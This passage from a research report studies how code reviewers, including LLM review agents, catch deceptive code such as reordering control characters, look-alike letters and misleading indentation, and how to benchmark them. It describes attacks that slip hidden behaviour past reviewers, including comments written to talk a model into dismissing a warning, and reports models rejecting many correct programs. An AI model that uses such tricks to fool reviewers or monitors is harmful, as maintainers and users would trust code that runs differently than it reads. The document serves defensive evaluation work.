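A tool can also compare the code with a cleaned copy. Schwarz recommends a version of this called a "dual-view" check, in which the tool warns if cleaning removed control or formatting characters. Schwarz also recommends logging every dropped or replaced code point and requiring approval when risky ones appear near code.

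Keeping only the cleaned copy makes sense for some other tasks. *NormDetect* (2026), a system for detecting machine-written web pages, replaces or removes look-alike and formatting characters before passing the text to its language models. Those characters would only distract from the writing style it measures, but in code review they may be evidence that the code's displayed meaning differs from its executed meaning.

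Leroy and Davis propose a cleaning method for code. It splits each line into comments, strings, names and other parts, then adds invisible marks so that the parts appear in the right order even in a simple text viewer. If a direction character is still open at the end of a comment with code after it, the method closes that character. Closing one in a string would change the program's data, so the method reports an error instead.

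Running the method a second time changes nothing, so a project can clean all its files once and then reject any later change that the method would alter or can't convert.

Unicode's advice can conflict with a simple ban on direction characters. Its method puts one of these characters, the first-strong isolate, at the start of many Hebrew comments so that they display correctly. That character is on Rust's list of banned characters, so the Rust compiler would reject a file that followed the advice.

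Comparing copies is less useful for look-alike letters. In a Russian program, replacing each letter with a standard shape would change almost every name. A tool has to compare the names with each other instead. The Unicode Consortium announced a ready-made function for this, scheduled for release in October 2023, that also handles names that mix writing directions.

The same idea works for indentation if a formatter makes the copy. In a project that already formats every file, a misplaced line would stand out as one of the few differences.

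### Scan, model or both?

A scan alone suits a project like curl, where any unexpected character is suspicious. The scan reports such characters regardless of any reassuring comments. In a multilingual project, it may report too many harmless characters.

The main argument for using a model alone is that it could catch all three kinds of deception without a list. It might notice a statement outside its condition, or a security check that is part of a comment. The tests described earlier give little reason to rely on this. The model also may not receive the original characters. *TokSuite* (2025) explains that some tokenizers standardise Unicode text, which can merge two forms of é that a programming language treats as different.

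Models can also lose characters when they repeat text. In one of Schwarz's tests, three models had to put a string containing zero-width characters into JSON, 100 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash exactly reproduced the hidden characters in seven attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o never did, and nearly always left them out. A model that quotes a suspicious line in a review could lose the evidence in the same way.

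The third arrangement gives the model the scan's findings, with each hidden character written out as a visible code such as `<U+202E>`. The scan has already detected the character, so the model can be used to assess whether there is a good reason for it. A parser can add where each comment ends and which definition a name refers to. This seems the best arrangement for a project that uses several languages, though nobody appears to have tested it on these attacks.

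The most serious objection is that the model may dismiss a correct warning. In the GitHub search, a model that called every result harmless would have been right 98.8% of the time. An attacker could also supply an excuse, such as a comment saying that an Arabic translation needs the character. The studies described earlier differ on how easily such excuses mislead a model.

A project can limit this risk by letting the model explain and rank warnings but not dismiss them. A warning would stay open until someone removed the character or approved it. Most projects would have few warnings, so this would add little work.

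The people running a forge that checks millions of projects would be more tempted to let the model discard warnings. Spot checks of the discarded files would be a weak safeguard. In the hypothetical example with a 5% error rate, the model discards about 1,970 files, only one of which matters. A person who checked 100 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

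## How should agent-based review be evaluated?

No published benchmark appears to test review agents on deceptive code, but researchers have built many for code review in general. Their methods and mistakes are useful for designing a benchmark for deceptive code.

*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers and found that few benchmarks check a review by running code. Many instead score a comment by how much of its wording matches a human reviewer's. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found such scores unreliable, because a long, structured report can identify the same problem as a brief human remark while sharing few of its words.

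### Finding known bugs

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether review agents could find real bugs that had got into well-known Python projects. They started with SWE-Bench, a collection of bugs reported on GitHub and their fixes, and traced each bug's faulty lines to the pull request that added them. They kept a bug only if a single pull request was responsible and a language model judged that a careful review could have caught it. This left 584 bugs, including a set of 174 that the team also checked by hand.

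The agent reviews the original pull request without being told about the bug. A second model then labels each of the agent's comments as a hit on the known bug, some other valid suggestion, or noise.

The team ran two models on the smaller set in two ways. In one, the model reviewed the change once. In the other, it then reread its review and looked for bugs it had missed.

| Model and method | Known bugs found | Useful comments per noisy comment |
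|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, with rereading | 32.8% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, with rereading | 27.6% | 0.91 |

Rereading found more bugs but produced much more noise, leaving GPT-5-mini with more noisy comments than useful ones. Pereira and colleagues called this a basic trade-off in designing review agents.

Their later results contradict this. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) tested four models and had three other models judge the comments. Rereading improved both the detection rate and the share of useful comments for all four. The trade-off therefore isn't a general rule, and anyone testing a review agent has to measure both.

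The November results also show that a single measure can mislead. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs, while the best systems found about a third.

### Turning human comments into tests

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic tests instead of judging the wording of comments. A model wrote each test from a comment that a person had made on a real pull request. The test had to fail on the original code and pass once someone had fixed the problem. Of the 1,313 initial comments, 234 remained, from 184 pull requests.

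One way to score a review tool is to give its comments to a coding agent, which revises the code. If the revised code passes a test for the concern a human reviewer raised, the tool gets credit for raising the same concern.

Claude Code passed the most tests (32.1%), followed by Devin (24.8%), PR-Agent (23.1%) and Codex (20.1%). Together, the four tools passed 41.5%. The benchmark lists human reviewers at 100% because Zhang and colleagues kept only the human comments that had already led the coding agent to a passing fix, so this figure doesn't measure human skill.

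Also, only 42 of the 234 tests run the code, while the other 192 inspect its text or structure for an expected change. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field to hold text of any length. Claude Code flagged the same length limit but suggested raising it, and failed because the test checked for the name of the unlimited field type.

### What these benchmarks leave out

Neither *CR-Bench* nor the Code Review Agent Benchmark has a category for code whose displayed meaning differs from its executed meaning, and the way they were built makes such code unlikely to appear in them. *CR-Bench* is entirely in Python, where indentation is part of the grammar, so it can't contain a flaw like Apple's second `goto fail`, which was indented as if it were conditional. The Code Review Agent Benchmark starts from problems that human reviewers noticed, so it excludes any look-alike letters that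 fooled them.

An agent's instructions could also steer it away from the evidence. The one-pass prompt in *CR-Bench-v2* includes the instruction "Focus on actual bugs, not style or formatting issues." A model could reasonably treat a strange character or a badly indented line as formatting.

If deceptive files were added to the Code Review Agent Benchmark, a review tool could get credit for a problem it never mentioned. The coding agent might retype a line while fixing something else and accidentally drop a hidden character, as models often did in Schwarz's copying test. The revised code would then pass.

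Both benchmarks also contain only changes with a known problem, so they can show that a comment is unhelpful but not how often an agent objects to a change with no problems.

### Use matched items

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a benchmark for hardware designs, comes closer to what is needed. It contains 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The modules in each pair share a specification, but one is correct and the other has a bug. The reviewer sees one module at a time and decides whether it is correct.

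Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. A benchmark made only of buggy code would not have revealed this weakness.

A test of deceptive code needs three matched files: a clean file that does what it appears to do, a published deceptive example, and honest code with features similar to the deceptive example's. The third file shows whether the reviewer can recognise deception or just objects to anything unusual.

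| Family | Clean file | Published deceptive example | Honest code with similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The administrator check really runs | Boucher and Anderson's commenting-out program | A Hebrew comment with properly closed direction characters |
| Look-alike names | Two functions with clearly different names | The two `sayHello` functions | A Russian program with names such as `HTTPЗапрос` |
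| Misleading indentation | Layout and braces agree | Apple's `goto fail` code | Unusual layout that still matches the program's structure |

Misleading indentation has no multilingual version.

The results would be easier to explain with a fourth file that openly does what the deceptive program does, such as skipping the administrator check. If a model flags the open version but accepts the deceptive one, the disguise probably caused the miss. If it accepts both, it may not classify the behaviour as a problem.

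Testers should compile and run every file to confirm what it does, and open it in the chosen interface to confirm how it appears. The results can also depend on the software version, as they did for GCC and the false `sayHello`.

Benchmark answer keys often contain errors. Mahmud found six modules labeled buggy that were equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of how the simulator worked. Before they were removed, they accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs.

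*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often reject correct code. Farrag repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) and found that, for one set of programs, the original project's checking code defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag then found defects in 79 supposedly correct programs that had passed a first audit, so models that rejected those programs were right.

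### Score four outcomes

Wen and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, so the answers couldn't show whether a model had noticed the altered characters. A better test would score four outcomes separately instead of relying on a single "safe" or "unsafe" verdict. The table shows what a full answer to the `sayHello` example would include.

| Outcome | Successful answer |
|---|---|
| Notices an anomaly | One of the names contains an unexpected character |
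| Locates it | The H in one definition, and in the call that uses it, is Cyrillic |
| States the executed meaning | The program prints "Goodbye, World!" |
| Recommends the right action | Don't merge until the author explains or renames the function |

A reviewer can succeed at some of these and fail at others. One model might work out what reordered code does without noticing the control characters, while another might report a Cyrillic letter but call it a harmless typo.

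The right answer also depends on the file. If a harmless program uses Russian names, a model is correct to note that the code contains Cyrillic. The review is a false alarm if the model claims that the names are deceptive or recommends rejecting the change.

Evaluations should check whether a reviewer identifies the actual defect, as well as whether its verdict is correct. In Mahmud's results, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but identified the actual defect in only 41%. A model that objects to most code will label many buggy modules correctly without finding the defect.

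Testers should score the ordinary review first, then ask follow-up questions. Asking "What does this program print?" is a good way to check the third outcome, but it also prompts the model to follow the program closely, which it might not have done otherwise.

Wherever possible, it is better to score reviews against fixed answers than to rely on a model's opinion. A script can compare a line number or predicted output with the correct one. Free-text comments need more judgement, and in *CR-Bench-v2* the three judging models gave noticeably different scores to the same comments. One of these models agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71.7% of 60 comments, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 48% to 75%.

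The deceptive file could also fool a judging model, so the model should receive an answer key that describes the trick in ordinary words and writes out the relevant code points. Before relying on judging models, Farrag tested them on explanations already known to be right or wrong, and the same precaution would work here.

The results also need clear labels. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* uses "false positive" for buggy code that a model accepts, which is usually called a false negative in security scanning.

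### Change one condition at a time

Testers can start with one basic set-up, such as a model that receives a diff as raw text with a general request to review it and no tools. They can then change one condition at a time:

- raw text or a screenshot
- a diff or the whole file
- a general instruction or a specific one
- no tools or access to tools

Comparing the model's reviews of screenshots with its reviews of the same code as text shows whether receiving the stored characters gives it an advantage. The tester has to report the font and the program that displayed the code.

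More context won't necessarily help. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models either a diff with a summary or the same material with increasing amounts of surrounding information. All eight scored lower with the fullest context than with just the diff and summary, even though the fullest context was only about 500 tokens longer. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are now old, so the result may not hold for newer ones. More context may also help with look-alike names, because the whole file may include a second definition that the diff leaves out.

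How an agent gets its context also matters. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic search supplied irrelevant code and left the model little better off than with the diff alone. It argues that agents have an advantage when they can look up what they need. A test that allows tools should therefore record which ones the agent used.

A general instruction might ask the model to review the change, which is closer to everyday use. A specific one might ask it to check for text that displays differently from how it runs, which tests whether the model can find the deception when told what to look for.

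Small changes in the prompt's wording can also affect the verdicts. Farrag asked six models for a verdict alone, then for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. With corrected labels, the longer request raised the share of correct programs they rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%. Mahmud found that some weaker models were considerably more accurate when asked to give their reasons before the verdict instead of after it.

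Details outside the code also need to stay the same. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) gives an example in which a model missed a vulnerability when told that a principal security engineer wrote the code, but found it when told that a junior developer did.

Changing one condition at a time requires five set-ups, while testing every combination would require sixteen. The shorter plan can miss conditions that work only together, like the hint and the code tool in Graves's experiment. A sixth set-up with both a specific instruction and tools would be worth adding.

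### Include a scan and human reviewers

A character scan should also check every file. If it finds all the reordered examples, a model that also finds them adds nothing to detection. The model might still be useful if it raises fewer false alarms about the Hebrew comments or explains what the deceptive code does. For misleading indentation, a fair test would compare the model with a compiler warning or a formatter.

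Testers should also try the model with the scan's results, since the two may work best together.

For a direct comparison, human reviewers and the model need to see the same interface. If people see a GitHub page, the model should get a screenshot of that page, including any warning. A separate comparison that gives the model the usual raw text would measure the practical difference between human and model review, but part of any difference would come from the display rather than from skill.

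The people should also get the same instructions, which made a large difference in Braz and colleagues' experiment, and the same access to tools.

Few benchmarks make this comparison. Kumar found that models detected 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, but did not measure how many a second human reviewer would find. Kumar instead estimates the gap between people and models from earlier literature.

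### What could make the results misleading?

The most obvious risk is testing on famous examples. Boucher and Anderson's programs and Apple's flaw have been public for years, so a model may recognise them from its training data and could then explain them well without working out what the code does.

For ordinary code review, Kumar reduced the chance that a model had already seen the code by taking precautions such as choosing recent pull requests and favouring less popular projects. These precautions are harder to apply to a small group of well-known attacks. Removing telltale file names and comments would help, but a model might still recognise the program.

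A test should therefore include private items as well as published ones. The people who hold the private items should limit access, publish overall results but not the files, and avoid services that might keep the files or use them for training. They can publish a cryptographic hash of the set before testing, so an independent auditor can later confirm nobody changed it.

If a model does much better on the published examples than on the private ones, memorisation is a likely reason. The private examples might also be harder, so testers should compare how the scan and the human reviewers do on both sets. Results on the published examples are still useful because other researchers can repeat them.

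Short demonstrations may also be easier than real cases, so a high score on a ten-line example is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would handle a long pull request in a real project. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud compared bugs made by changing a single operator with real mistakes by code-writing models. Reviewers missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs and 28 of 504 real ones.

The harness could also change the test without anyone noticing, for example by removing control characters. Testers should save the exact input to the model and compare its code points with those in the original file.

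Farrag's experience shows that a few spot checks may not be enough. In one part of that study, Farrag gave reviewers the results of running each program on some examples. A later check of every item found errors in these results for 389 of 1,036 programs, and Farrag had to repeat the affected reviews.

When the harness has changed a file, the scoring should depend on the purpose of the test. If the test compares models, the file should not count as a model's mistake. If it evaluates a finished review product, the file should count as a miss, because the customer would have received no warning.

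A prompt can also give away the answer. The instruction "Find the hidden character" reveals that there is one, and so does an answer form with a space for the character's code point. If every file in a test is deceptive, human reviewers and any agent that remembers earlier files can eventually infer that the next one is too.

Real attacks are rare, so even a test set with one deceptive file in three is very different from ordinary review. A model's estimate of how common attacks are can affect its answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to identify AI-written text and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. The higher figure often made them much more likely to answer "AI", but had little effect on how well they could distinguish AI-written text from human-written text.

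The instructions should therefore not mention how many files are deceptive. Testers can also scatter the deceptive files among many more ordinary changes. They still need enough deceptive files to measure the miss rate, so they should report the error rates separately and recalculate the expected number of false warnings for a realistic setting, as in the earlier example.

### What can 50 items show?

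If a reviewer catches the deception in all 50 deceptive test files, its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate could be higher.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching all 50 items is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance is 36% if the miss rate is 2%, and still 5% if the miss rate is 5.8%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect result rules out only miss rates above about 6%. Dividing three by the number of items gives nearly the same limit.

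The 6% figure is a one-sided upper limit. A standard 95% interval, which allows for error in both directions, would put the limit at about 7%. The reviewer would have to catch about 300 deceptive files in a row to lower the one-sided limit to 1%.

The files also need to be reasonably independent. Testing ten programs five times each gives 50 results, but from only ten programs. If the model gives the same answer every time, catching all ten rules out only miss rates above about 26%. In Mahmud's tests, three models each gave the same verdict in all five runs on 93–94% of the modules, so repeated runs were a poor substitute for new modules.

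Common formulas for confidence intervals can hide this uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula gives an interval of zero width when a model gets everything right, as if its true error rate were known to be zero. They recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval for small tests.

The bootstrap, which resamples the results, is unreliable for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested interval methods on small sets of yes-or-no results. With 15 items, the basic bootstrap interval contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval.

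Comparisons between two set-ups should test both on the same files. Suppose a model with tools catches eight deceptive files that it missed without them, but misses one that it caught without them. If tools made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If the model instead gained four files and lost none, the probability would be 12.5%, which is much weaker evidence that tools matter, even though every change was an improvement.

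### Why a high hit rate isn't enough

A reviewer that flags every file will catch every attack. To tell whether a reviewer detects deception or just flags most files, testers need both the hit rate (the share of deceptive files the reviewer flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of honest files it flags).

Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that a reviewer has some amount of evidence about each file and warns when that evidence passes a threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how much the evidence differs between the two kinds of file. The criterion, *c*, measures where the reviewer sets the threshold.

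Both use a function, z, that converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes zero, higher rates become positive and lower ones negative:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A hit rate of 90% gives a z of 1.28, and a false-alarm rate of 5% gives a z of −1.64. The sensitivity is therefore 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9, and the criterion is about 0.18. A positive criterion means the reviewer is slightly biased against raising warnings.

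The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.18 |
| Raises warnings readily | 99% | 27% | 2.9 | −0.86 |
| Raises warnings reluctantly | 70% | 0.8% | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Flags nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |

The first and last reviewers have the same hit rate, but the last can't tell deceptive code from honest code at all. The first three are equally good at telling them apart, but the second would object to more than a quarter of honest files, and the third would miss nearly a third of the attacks. Testers should therefore report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate along with d′.

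In Mahmud's results, GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of the hardware bugs, slightly more than Claude Haiku 5.5, which caught 96.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, compared with 1.8% for Haiku. From these rates, d′ works out to about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 3.9 for Haiku.

d′ also helps show what a new prompt has changed. If a specific instruction raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, d′ may stay about the same, which would mean that the model flags code more readily but is no better at recognising deception. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models deciding whether to refuse unsafe requests.

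The formula fails when a reviewer catches every deceptive file or flags no honest ones, because z is infinite at 100% and 0%. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to each count before calculating the rates. In a small test, a few files can still change the result substantially. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 deceptive files and wrongly flags 5 of 100 honest ones, its d′ is 2.9, but the true value could plausibly be from about 2.3 to 3.6.

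The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest files the testers include. Suppose a reviewer flags none of 100 clean English files but flags 10 of 20 honest multilingual ones. Its overall false-alarm rate is 8.3%, and with a 90% hit rate its d′ would be 2.7. On the multilingual files alone, the false-alarm rate is 50%, and d′ falls to 1.3 at the same hit rate. A team that writes code in Russian or Hebrew needs the multilingual figures.
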